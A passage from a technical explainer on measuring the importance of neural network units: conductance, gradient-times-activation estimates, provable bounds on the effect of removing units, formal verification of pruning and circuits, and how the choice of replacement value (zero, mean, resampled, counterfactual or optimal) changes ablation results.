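Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use a shared path that runs through the input. It starts at a baseline, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual image, gradually brightening it. At each point they multiply the slope of the output with respect to the unit by the rate at which the unit's activation is changing. Adding up these products gives the unit's conductance:

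conductance = ∫₀¹ (dy/dh) · (dh/ds) ds

where s runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. This extends integrated gradients, a method that divides a prediction among the pixels of an image, to hidden units. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the output on the actual input minus the output on the baseline.

Conductance deals with saturation. Take a unit with activation 2x that feeds an output capped at 1, with x = 1 as the input and 0 as the baseline. The output is already at its cap, so gradient times activation is zero. The conductance is 1, because the output rose from 0 to 1 through this unit during the first half of the path. (Dhamdhere and colleagues give this example with a maximum where it needs a minimum.)

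But conductance measures how much of the change between two inputs passes through a unit, which can differ from the effect of removing the unit. A unit whose activation is always 1 and whose outgoing weight is 10 has a conductance of zero, because its activation never changes along the path, yet removing it lowers the output by 10. The opposite can happen when two units are redundant. If both have activation x and the output is their sum, capped at 1, each has a conductance of 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 1. Removing either one at x = 1 has no effect, because the other keeps the output at 1.

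Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with actual ablations in an image classifier of the Inception type. They took 100 images and, for each measure, the ten filters that it ranked highest on each image. Then they disabled these filters one at a time by setting the bias to minus infinity, which forces a ReLU to output zero, and recorded the drop in the score of the predicted label before the softmax. The correlation between each measure and the drop was as follows:

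| Measure | Correlation with the ablation effect |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Gradient averaged along the input path | 0.49 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that this comparison favours gradient times activation, because removing filters one by one is much like computing a gradient. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure a filter's contribution in some broader sense, but the resemblance is an advantage when estimating the effect of removing a single filter. Each measure was tested on its own top filters, so the correlations don't all cover the same filters, and they don't show how well any measure works for low-scoring ones.

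Conductance did better in other tests. Disabling the filters with the highest conductance changed the predicted label after an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters. Dhamdhere and colleagues also used each measure to select a few filters important for a class, and trained a new classifier on those filters alone. With five filters, average accuracy over four sets of labels was 69 per cent for conductance and 57 per cent for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the figures were 88 and 84 per cent. Training a new classifier tests whether the filters carry information about the class, not how much the original network loses without them.

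*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) estimates that integrated gradients takes roughly 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, compared with one for gradient times activation. Conductance has also been used to choose which parts of a network to retrain. *RAM++* (2025) adapts it to rank the layers of an image-restoration network and fine-tunes only the highest-ranked ones.

### Estimating a replacement

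Gradient times activation estimates what happens when the activation drops to zero. If the experimenter replaces the activation h with some other reference value r, the same straight-line reasoning gives

effect of the replacement ≈ (h − r) · dy/dh

Setting r = 0 gives gradient times activation again. If r is the unit's average activation instead, the nearly constant unit's score drops from about 10 to 0.1, as it did with the corrected score in continual backpropagation.

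A reference value close to the actual activation also makes the estimate more accurate, because the slope changes less over a shorter distance. In the tanh example, replacing h = 1 with 0 has an effect 34 times as large as the estimate. Replacing it with 0.9 lowers the output by 0.0040, and the estimate is 0.0030. However, this more accurate estimate is for a different, milder intervention with a much smaller effect.

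*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses two kinds of gradient-based scores to find important neurons in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. One score estimates a neuron's contribution on the original input, and the other estimates the effect of replacing its activation with the value from a contrasting input. The method first replaces some of the model's nonlinear parts with local linear approximations. These approximations could bias the ranking, so the paper checks the top neurons against integrated gradients.

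When scoring a neuron, the paper also blocks the gradient from passing through the hidden units of other layers, so that it travels only through the residual stream and the attention heads. The score therefore omits any response by later hidden units, which a real ablation would include. The main finding, that a small number of neurons accounts for most of the effect, also held when the analysis was repeated with the full gradient. That is reassuring about the group of neurons selected, though not necessarily about each neuron's score.

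### Accuracy in language models

Shilov and colleagues tested gradient times activation in Llama-3.1-8B against 28 neurons in layer 18 that other researchers had already linked to arithmetic. Those researchers had used a more laborious method, learning the directions in the layer's output that carry the calculation and then selecting the neurons whose outputs lie along them. For each of four kinds of prompt, Shilov's team ranked the layer's neurons by the average size of their scores over 256 prompts and took the top 40. These included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty neurons chosen at random from the layer would usually include none.

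The scores measure the effect on the top token's log probability, which brings back part of the problem with squared error. When the model is almost certain of a token, that token's log probability is near its maximum, and small changes barely affect it, so all the scores on that prompt shrink. The ranking of neurons within a prompt may stay the same, but an average over prompts gives more weight to prompts where the model is unsure.

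A larger test compared eight ways of scoring neurons. Shilov and colleagues took the top five neurons per layer on each prompt, formed groups from neurons that often appeared together, and tested the groups by ablation. A group counted as explaining a prompt if, within some set of layers, removing it changed the prediction substantially, while keeping it and removing almost all the other hidden units changed the prediction little. These are the results for five of the scores, with a baseline made by shuffling neurons between groups:

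| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 9.94% |
| Gradient × standardised activation | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |
| Activation × size of the outgoing weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |

Activation times outgoing weight, which needs no backward pass, did no better than shuffled groups. Most of the improvement came from using the gradient, and multiplying the gradient by the activation improved the results further. The choice of output mattered less. The groups explained just under 9 per cent with the gradient of either the actual next token in the text or the gap between the model's top two tokens.

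However, both tests on Llama are indirect, because the arithmetic neurons were not selected by their individual removal effects and the ablations removed whole groups. The tests are good evidence that gradient times activation finds candidates worth testing in a large language model, but they don't establish how close its estimate is to the effect of removing any one neuron. The correlation of 0.92 in the image classifier measures this more directly, but on a much smaller network.

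## How large can the effect of removing a unit be?

Gradient times activation can overestimate or underestimate the effect of removing a unit, and you can't tell which from the score. Anyone who wants to delete units from a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions needs a proven upper bound on that effect. The simplest one takes a handful of multiplications.

### Following the change through the network

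In a plain feed-forward network, removing a unit with activation h subtracts h times the matching outgoing weight from each total in the next layer. If v is the list of outgoing weights, the size of this change is exactly |h| · ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Every later step can enlarge the change only by a limited factor. For an activation function, the limit is its steepest slope, or Lipschitz constant. If this constant is K, two totals that differ by d produce activations that differ by at most K·d. ReLU and tanh have K = 1, and the sigmoid has K = ¼. For a matrix of weights W, the limit is the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Biases play no part, since they are the same with and without the unit. Multiplying the factors gives

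size of the removal effect ≤ |h| · ‖v‖ · K‖W₁‖ · K‖W₂‖ · … · K‖Wₘ‖

where W₁ to Wₘ are the weight matrices that come after the removed unit's own outgoing weights, and the output is linear. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) derives the same kind of product for a change in a network's input. Removing a unit is a change that starts partway through.

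Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.5 and outgoing weights of norm 0.4, and three matrices of norm 2 follow, with ReLUs in between. Removing the unit causes an initial change of norm 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and each matrix can at most double it, so the removal effect is at most 1.6. The effect could also be zero, for example if the unit feeds only ReLUs that stay off with or without it.

The effect reaches 1.6 only if no ReLU blocks any part of the change and the change arrives at each matrix in exactly the direction that the matrix stretches most. This is unlikely at even one layer, and the bound assumes that it happens at every layer. With ten later matrices instead of three, the bound for the same unit would be about 205. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of bound loose because spectral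 norms are rarely below 1, so the product grows exponentially with the number of layers.

We can avoid this by building the network so that the product stays small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on layers with a controlled Lipschitz constant, which yield guarantees that take only a single forward pass to compute. If every factor after the removed unit is at most 1, removing our unit can't change the output by more than 0.2, however many layers follow. The product isn't available in this simple form for an ordinary transformer, because normalisation divides by the size of a vector, and the slope of that division becomes extremely steep as the size approaches zero.

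Removing a unit from a classifier usually matters only if it changes the answer, so the certifier bounds how much the difference between two logits can change. Each logit has its own row of weights in the last matrix, so this difference can change by at most the size of the change entering the last layer times the norm of the difference between the two rows. In the worked example, the change entering the last layer is at most 0.8. If the difference between the rows has norm 1.5, the difference between the logits changes by at most 1.2, so an answer whose logit is 2 points higher than another's still has the higher logit after the unit is removed.

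The bound is also tighter if it uses the slopes near the actual input instead of the steepest slopes anywhere. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which studies networks trained by reinforcement learning, reports that such a local bound is never larger than the global product and often much smaller. For a removal, the bound must cover the slopes all the way from the intact activation to zero, because the slope at the intact activation alone can be too small. In the earlier example, y = tanh(3h), the steepest slope between h = 1 and h = 0 is 3, so a valid bound is 3, about three times the true effect. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) bounds the slope along the whole path between the intact and the pruned network, then multiplies that limit by the size of the removed part on the data.

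### How many units can a network lose?

*When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) approaches the problem through hardware failure. On some chips each neuron is a physical part that can break, and nobody can retrain the chip in the middle of a flight. A neuron that "crashes" sends zero from then on, just like an ablated unit.

Their basic theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, activations between 0 and 1, and a linear output. Suppose the network's error is never more than ε′, and the application can accept an error of up to ε. Then the network can lose any m units and still be accurate enough, provided that

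m ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

where w is the size of the largest output weight. If the intact network errs by at most 0.05 and the application accepts 0.15, the spare accuracy is 0.1. With a largest output weight of 0.05, the network can lose any two units.

The proof follows from the output being a weighted sum. Removing m units removes m terms. No activation is above 1 and no weight is larger than w, so each term is at most w and removing m of them changes the output by at most m·w. Adding the network's existing error gives a total error of at most ε′ + m·w, which is within ε whenever the condition holds.

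The theorem is useful because it holds no matter which neurons fail. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) gives the example of a chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 of them during ten years in orbit. Without the theorem, an engineer would have to test about 2 × 10⁴⁰ possible sets of 50 on every input. With it, the engineer needs only the largest weight and the spare accuracy.

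El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call the bound tight, but a network reaches it only if the removed units all have the largest weight, with the same sign, and are almost fully active on the same input. The intact network's error on that input must also be close to its maximum, in the direction that the removal pushes the output. Their proof assumes that such an input exists. So these numbers alone don't guarantee that a network can lose a third unit, but a particular network may well survive losing three. For instance, if no input activates more than two of the units, the network above could lose all of them and its output would still change by at most 0.1.

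A single large weight can also make the guarantee useless. If one output weight is 0.2 and all the others are 0.001, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network can tolerate losing even one unit, because the lost unit might be the one with the large weight. This is reasonable for hardware, where nobody chooses which part breaks. But someone who chooses which units to remove can add up the actual weights and see that they can remove a hundred of the small units together.

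### Why bounds add when effects don't

The proof adds up the separate bounds for the removed units. With a linear output, this works because the removal effects themselves add up. In a deeper network the effects generally don't add up, because units interact, but the bounds for units in one layer can still be added.

The reason is that interactions arise only after the next layer's totals. Removing one unit leaves the activations of the others in its layer unchanged, so removing units 1 and 2 together changes the next layer's totals by exactly h₁v₁ + h₂v₂. The length of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, and everything downstream can enlarge the change by at most the same factor G as before:

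joint effect ≤ G · ‖h₁v₁ + h₂v₂‖ ≤ G · |h₁|·‖v₁‖ + G · |h₂|·‖v₂‖

The two terms on the right are the separate bounds. The two redundant units from the conductance example show why this is useful. Their sum, capped at 1, can be written as

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂)

When both activations are 1, removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1. Adding the two measured effects would suggest that removing both has no effect. Each unit's bound is 1, and the sum of the bounds, 2, is a valid bound on the joint effect.

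This lets an engineer use calculations on single units to bound the effect of removing a whole group. Removing ten units with bounds of 0.01 each can change the output by at most 0.1. But for 300 such units, the bound is 3, which may be too loose to be useful even if the true joint effect is small.

### Several hidden layers

For deeper networks, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui define a quantity they call forward error propagation. They designed it for units that send arbitrary wrong values up to some limit. For removed units, the limit is the largest possible activation. For a single removed unit with an activation of at most 1, their formula becomes

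effect ≤ w_out · (K · N · w) · (K · N · w) · …

with one bracket for each hidden layer after the unit's own. Here N is the number of units in that later layer, w is the largest weight coming into it, and w_out is the largest output weight. Each bracket is the most that a layer can add to the error. All N units can receive the change through the largest weight, pass on K times as much, and push the next total in the same direction.

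If every layer has 100 sigmoid units and a largest weight of 0.1, each bracket is ¼ × 100 × 0.1 = 2.5. The bound for removing a unit is then 0.1 in the last hidden layer, 0.25 one layer earlier, and about 9.8 five layers before the last. With tanh units, the bracket is 10 and the bound five layers before the last is 10,000. If the bracket is below 1, the bound shrinks with distance from the output. When several units fail, the full formula adds up their contributions across layers and counts only the surviving units in each later layer.

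Multiplying the number of units by the largest weight is cruder than using the spectral norm. Suppose each of 100 units feeds only one unit in the next layer, a different one each time, with a weight of 0.1. The weight matrix then has a spectral norm of 0.1, while the cruder method gives 10, which is 100 times as large.

The growth also appears in experiments. El Mhamdi and colleagues varied the slope of the ReLU in random networks with four layers of four units, small enough to test every possible set of removed units. The measured error rose with the fourth power of the slope, as the formula predicts. With sigmoids, the rise levelled off once the slope was large, because saturated units pass on little of the change.

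### Averages over random removals

The worst-case error can be much larger than the typical error. In the random ReLU networks, the largest error on any input was on average about a hundred times the error averaged over inputs, with the most damaging set of units removed in both cases. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore also looked for a bound on the average error when the failing units are chosen at random. For a network with one hidden layer, they could replace the largest output weight in the worst-case bound with the mean size of the output weights. If one output weight out of 100 is 1 and the rest are 0.01, the worst-case bound for losing one unit is 1, and the bound on the average is about 0.02.

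Their version for several layers multiplies the mean weights of successive layers, which isn't valid in general. Consider two hidden layers of two units each, with slopes of 1 and first-layer activations that are always 1. One first-layer unit has a weight of 2 to a second-layer unit, which has an output weight of 2. All other weights between the two layers and from the second layer to the output are zero. The mean weights are 0.5 and 1, and the formula gives a bound of 1 on the average effect of removing a random first-layer unit. But removing the connected unit changes the output by 4 and removing the other changes nothing, so the true average is 2. The formula fails because the large weights lie on the same path, which could easily happen during training.

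In their tests on handwritten digits, the measured error stayed below the estimate. They removed every combination of up to five of the 48 hidden units, which took about 10¹¹ runs and two months of computing. The error was closest to the estimate in the network trained without dropout, a procedure that switches off random units during training, and fell further below it as the dropout rate increased.

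The 2019 work by El-Mhamdi and colleagues starts from the fact that an exact answer is out of reach. They prove that computing the average error under random failures is NP-hard, even approximately, which means that no known method avoids an explosion of computing time in the worst case. Their way out is to assume that each unit fails independently with a small probability p, between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. They also assume that layers are wide, with at least a hundred or so units, and smooth, so that neighbouring units compute similar things. Then gradient times activation is accurate enough to give the mean and the spread of the error:

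mean loss of output ≈ p · (sum of the scores)

variance ≈ p · (sum of the squared scores)

where a unit's score is its activation times the gradient. A standard result, Chebyshev's inequality, turns these into a guarantee. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, each with a score of 0.01, and p is 0.001. The mean loss is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0001. The probability that the loss exceeds 0.11 is then at most 0.0001 / 0.1², or 1 per cent, leaving aside the small error of the approximation.

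El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared this variance with the spectral product in small sigmoid networks they had trained with ten different dropout rates. They used each measure to predict which of two networks had trained with more dropout. Predictions from the variance were wrong for 3.6 per cent of pairs, and those from the two versions of the spectral product were wrong for 25 and 32 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. But dropout rate is only a stand-in for how well a network tolerates failures. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also acknowledge that the approximation can fail for ReLUs. And we can learn little about any one unit from a guarantee about random failures, since a network can depend entirely on a unit that rarely fails.

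### Bounds from a sample of inputs

A guarantee for particular units can be much tighter if it has to hold only for inputs like those the network normally receives. Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues (2019), in *SiPPing Neural Networks*, build one from the share that each connection supplies of the receiving unit's total. (Bullinaria divided contributions by the total in the same way.) When all weights and activations are positive, the sensitivity of a connection is

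s = the largest value of (weight × activation) / total

over a small random sample of inputs. They prove that on a new input from the same source, the connection's share is very likely to be at most C·s, where C is a moderate constant. The error from removing several connections is the sum of what they supplied, so it is at most C times the sum of their sensitivities, as a share of the total. If three connections have sensitivities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02 and C is 2, deleting all three lowers the total by at most 10 per cent.

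Negative contributions complicate this. If the positive contributions to a unit add up to 100 and the negative ones to −99, the total is 1, and losing 1 per cent of the positive part reduces it to zero. Baykal and colleagues treat the two parts separately and add a factor to the bound that grows as they cancel more closely, so the guarantee is weakest when large positive and negative contributions nearly balance.

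*Provable Filter Pruning for Efficient Neural Networks* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea from single connections to whole channels. A channel's sensitivity is the largest share it supplies to any total in the next layer, on any sampled input. The number of inputs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of channels, so a small sample is enough. The paper then tracks the errors through the layers to bound the change in the final output with a chosen probability. This bound doesn't apply to plain ablation, because the algorithm chooses at random which channels to keep, favouring sensitive ones, and scales them up to compensate on average for those removed.

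Both guarantees require that new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample and that the activations not be too erratic. Even then, they allow rare exceptions. A unit that responds to one input in a million would probably be inactive on the whole sample and get a sensitivity of zero. Deleting it is safe by the theorem's standard, because the one input on which it matters falls within the permitted probability of failure, but it may not be safe for the application if that input is important.

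### Proofs for every input in a region

Formal verification proves a statement about all inputs within set limits, such as "every pixel within 2 per cent of this image", so the result does not depend on which inputs happen to be sampled.

Interval arithmetic does this with the least computation. It starts with the range of each input and works out a range for every unit, layer by layer. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that these ranges are always valid but can be too wide, because the calculation ignores the dependence between units. If two units always have the same activation, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives it a range from −1 to 1. A removed unit whose effects cancel downstream would therefore still get a large bound.

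Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, avoid this by directly comparing the original network with a copy that lacks the unit. They use a verifier to check whether any permitted input gives the two networks different outputs. If none does, removing the unit has no effect anywhere in the region. This catches units that inspecting activations would miss. In one small example, a unit has an activation of 1 when the input is 1. Removing it changes the next two layers, but the output is still 12. The changes cancel on every other input too. For classifiers, they also check the weaker condition that no input's label changes.

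Lahav and Katz tested their methods on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Over all possible inputs, only about 4 per cent of the units turned out to be always off. To remove more, they replaced some ReLUs with the closest straight line, kept the error of each replacement below a threshold, and bounded the combined effect on the output:

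| Largest error allowed per unit | Units removed in total | Guaranteed limit on output error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4.2% | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 4.6% | 2.64 |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 525.1 |

These replacements use a line instead of zero, but they show how quickly a layer-by-layer bound can become too large. Lahav and Katz describe the bounds as "far from tight".

Narrowing the region of inputs helped far more. They divided the inputs into 32,768 small regions and ran the full method on 50 of them. On average, it could remove 82.5 per cent of the units while keeping the label the same for every input in the region. Some of these units were always on, and the method merged them into the next layer instead of zeroing them. It removed every hidden unit in some regions, but only 58 per cent in another. So a unit that can be removed for one kind of encounter between aircraft may be needed for another,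 and a proof that it can be removed holds only for the region the proof covers.

More recent work applies this approach to circuits, small sets of units that researchers claim produce a network's behaviour. The usual evidence for such a claim is that the output hardly changes when everything else is ablated. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that this holds for all inputs close to given images. Like Lahav and Katz, they run the intact and ablated networks side by side, and the verifier has to show that the two networks' logits never differ by more than a set tolerance.

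To see what the proof adds, they searched for circuits in two ways. Both searches started with the full network and tried zeroing its units one at a time (or its filters, in every case but the digits), leaving each at zero if the logits stayed within the tolerance. One search checked the logits only on sampled inputs, and the other required a proof for the whole region.

| Images | Sample-checked circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sample-checked | Average size, proved | Average time, sample-checked | Average time, proved |
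|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

Fewer than half of the circuits checked on sampled images stayed within tolerance when those images were changed slightly. Making them reliable took only one to three more units on average, so the original searches had zeroed a few units whose effect was small on the sampled images but exceeded the tolerance on nearby ones. This is a strong reason to distrust removal effects measured on a handful of inputs, though the failure rate is partly due to the strict standard, under which a circuit fails if it exceeds the tolerance on any input in the region.

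Proofs of this kind increased computing time by a factor of 2,000 or more for networks that are tiny by present standards. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models. Such proofs are not currently practical for a language model with hundreds of thousands of hidden units.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the choice of components stays the same after up to a certain number of edits to the dataset used to find them. This guarantee doesn't limit the effect of removing components, so a certified circuit's output could still differ from the full network's by a large amount.

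### What an upper bound can't certify

A small upper bound on the effect of removing a unit shows that the unit is dispensable on the inputs the bound covers. A bound calculated from the activation on one input covers only that input. To cover a region, the calculation has to use the largest activation in that region.

A large bound, however, doesn't show that a unit matters. The unit with a bound of 1.6 might have no effect on any input. El Mhamdi and colleagues overlook this when they use their estimate to predict which digit classifiers can lose three units while keeping the average error below 0.15. They conclude that the networks trained with dropout can lose three units, which would follow from a valid bound below 0.15. They also conclude that the network trained without dropout can't, but no upper bound could establish that. This second conclusion might still be true, but the evidence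 for it is that the network's measured errors were close to the estimate.

Comparing bounds before and after a removal can be just as misleading. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* proves that removing weights never raises a certain bound on how sensitive a network is to changes in its input, but the actual sensitivity can still rise. Suppose both activations in the network y = 3h₁ − 2h₂ equal the input x, so the output is x. Removing the second hidden unit makes the output 3x, which changes three times as fast with the input, even though a bound that adds up the sizes of the weights falls from 5 to 3.

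One input on which removing a unit has a large effect is enough to show that the unit matters, but no number of inputs without an effect can prove that it is dispensable everywhere. Lahav and Katz use this asymmetry when they search for units that are always on or always off. Before starting the slow proofs, they run 100,000 random inputs through the network and discard every candidate that switches even once. In the small regions of ACAS Xu, this cut the candidates from 31.5 to 5.1 per cent of the units, and only the remaining candidates needed a formal proof.

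## What should stand in for the removed unit?

Zeroing a unit's outgoing weights compares its actual activation with an activation of 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect 0 to be a neutral value for a network's components. If it were neutral, it would be the obvious value to compare against.

### Zero is a convention

The sigmoid and tanh functions have the same shape and differ only in scale and position:

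tanh(z) = 2 · sigmoid(2z) − 1

A tanh unit with total z and outgoing weight v sends v · tanh(z) to the next unit, which equals 2v · sigmoid(2z) − v. We can therefore swap it for a sigmoid unit if we double its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, and subtract v from the next unit's bias. The network's output stays the same on every input, but the effect of zeroing the unit changes. With v = 5, the effects on the next unit's total are:

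| z | Zeroing the tanh unit | Zeroing the sigmoid unit |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4.98 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.98 | 9.98 |

When z is strongly negative, zeroing the tanh unit changes the total by almost the full weight, while zeroing the sigmoid unit barely changes it. We can't use the network's behaviour to decide which figure is right, because it is the same in both versions. Gradient times activation has the same problem, since it estimates the same effect.

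Mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over many inputs, gives the same result in both versions because the average shifts and stretches along with the activation. The experimenter still has to choose whether to average before or after the activation function. If a ReLU unit's total is −1 or 1 equally often, averaging before the ReLU gives a total of 0 and therefore an activation of 0, while averaging after it gives an activation of 0.5.

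### What zero and the mean count as importance

Suppose a unit feeds a linear output with weight v, and we replace its activation h with a constant r. The output changes by v(h − r). If μ is the average activation, we can split h − r into (h − μ) and (μ − r). The first part averages to zero, so the cross term disappears when we square and average over inputs:

average squared change = v² · (variance of h + (μ − r)²)

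The mean squared error from ablation is therefore v² · variance if the unit's activation is replaced with its mean, and v² · (variance + μ²) if it is replaced with zero. The nearly constant unit from earlier has an outgoing weight of 10 and an activation that is 1.00 or 1.02, equally often. For this unit, the error is 0.01 with mean ablation and 102.02 with zero ablation, about ten thousand times as much.

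Mean ablation measures only the effect of how a unit's activation varies across inputs, which is the only part that carries information about the current input. Zero ablation also measures the effect of the unit's constant contribution. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction for attention heads. It deliberately uses zero ablation as an aggressive test, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on those heads under complete removal.

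Which value to use depends on the purpose. Setting the unit to zero shows what happens if an engineer deletes it and adjusts nothing else. If the engineer also adds the unit's mean contribution, v · μ, to the next layer's bias, this is equivalent to mean ablation. The mean is also the better choice for finding out what information the unit provides.

However, the mean depends on which inputs we average over. Imagine a unit whose activation is 5 on every prompt of some task and 0 on all other text. If we average over the task's prompts, the replacement is 5 and nothing changes. If we average over a general collection of text, the replacement is close to 0 and the model may fail the task. So averaging over the task's prompts can hide the importance of a unit that the whole task depends on.

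### Values from other inputs

Resample ablation replaces the unit's activation with its value on another input, chosen at random. This shows how the network behaves when the activation reflects the wrong input. If the output is linear and v is the unit's outgoing weight, the average squared change in the output is 2v² · variance, because the original and replacement activations vary independently. This is twice the average squared change from replacing the activation with its mean, although neither replacement carries any information about the current input.

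The extra loss comes from false information. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the removal of the unit's information about the input. In their example, a classifier relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is missing, the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If the component instead has its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of one and the loss is infinite.

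Counterfactual ablation replaces a unit's activation with the one it has on a matched input that differs in one relevant respect. For a prompt about a conflict that started in 1812 and ended in 18__, researchers change the starting year to one ending in 01, so that every completion is equally valid. This shows how much the unit helps distinguish the two prompts. A unit that tracks the sentence's grammar would have nearly the same activation on both, so it would score close to zero even if the model couldn't work without it. Li and Janson add that researchers have to devise suitable pairs for each task, and that the replacement activation can still carry information about the original input.

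The choice of matched input matters a great deal. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected the 0.1 per cent of neurons most important for each of 46 tasks. In Qwen2.5-32B, they then ablated each set in three ways and measured the drop in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind, in percentage points:

| Kind of task | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
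|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Han and colleagues call counterfactual values "actively misleading" because they push the model towards the wrong answer. In an addition task, for instance, the prompt 86 + 15 gets activations from 86 + 16. They also selected the neurons using a gradient-based estimate of the counterfactual effect, which probably also widened the gap. All three methods still supported their main finding, that neurons important for one kind of task matter much less for the others.

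### The best constant

Li and Janson start from a different question: how well could the model have done without any information from this component? Their answer, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that minimises the expected loss:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(output with the component fixed at a, intact output)]

Here E is the average over the task's inputs, and L measures how far the ablated output is from the intact one. There is no general formula for a*, so the search for it starts at the mean and proceeds by gradient descent.

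If the output is linear in the unit's activation and change is measured by squared difference, the best constant to substitute is the mean activation. Otherwise the best constant can be quite different from the mean. Suppose y = |h|, and h is −1 or 1 equally often. The intact output is 1 for both values of h. Mean ablation sets h to 0, a value it never takes, and the output drops to 0. Fixing h at 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the measured effect of removing the unit is zero when the best constant replaces it.

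No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower expected loss than the best constant. If the replacement is random, as in resampling, its expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any loss above that minimum must therefore be due to spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the 156 attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small. In each test prompt, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient.

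| Replacement | Loss from optimal ablation as a share of the loss from this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zeroing caused about nine times as much loss as substituting the best constant. Resampling seems to have caused nearly twice as much loss as substituting the mean, as the linear formula predicts. But the formula also predicts that the mean is the best constant, and the best constant caused only a third as much loss as the mean. Later layers must therefore have responded in a far from linear way.

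Counterfactual ablation did only slightly more damage than optimal ablation here, whereas in Han's experiment it was by far the most damaging method. This is probably because Li and Janson's matched prompts contained random other names, so the activations taken from them favoured neither candidate. In Han's matched prompts, the competing answer was the correct one.

These results concern whole heads and layers, whose outputs are long lists of numbers. A single neuron outputs only one number, so replacing it with an optimal constant may improve less on using the mean. Li and Janson acknowledge that an optimal constant might activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

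### Unfamiliar internal states

A common objection to ablation is that it puts later layers into states they never met in training. Their response may then have little to do with what the unit normally contributes. Suppose two units always have the same activation, which is 1 or 3 equally often, and the output is

y = h₁ + 10 · |h₁ − h₂|

Normally the difference between the two units is zero, so y = h₁. If replacing h₁ with its mean, 2, affected only the first term, the output would change by 1. But the replacement also makes the two units differ, which changes the output to 12 on every input. The average squared change is 101 instead of 1, so nearly all of the damage comes from the intervention rather than from lost information.

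Other replacements don't solve this. Replacing the activation with zero gives 405. Resampling uses only values that the unit often takes, but it still gives 202 because the combination of the two activations is unusual. Even optimal ablation, which uses the best constant (about 1.8), gives 97. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing.

They also argue against judging a replacement by whether it creates an unfamiliar state. A neuron's activation can usually be worked out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that never occurs naturally. This does no harm if later layers process the new combination as they would the original. Conversely, a familiar state can cause errors in later layers if it belongs to a different input.

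One way to make zeroed units normal for the network is to train it with dropout. Li and Janson agree that zero ablation then measures lost information accurately. But retraining produces a different network, and dropout tends to make units duplicate one another's functions, so it is harder to say what any one of them does.

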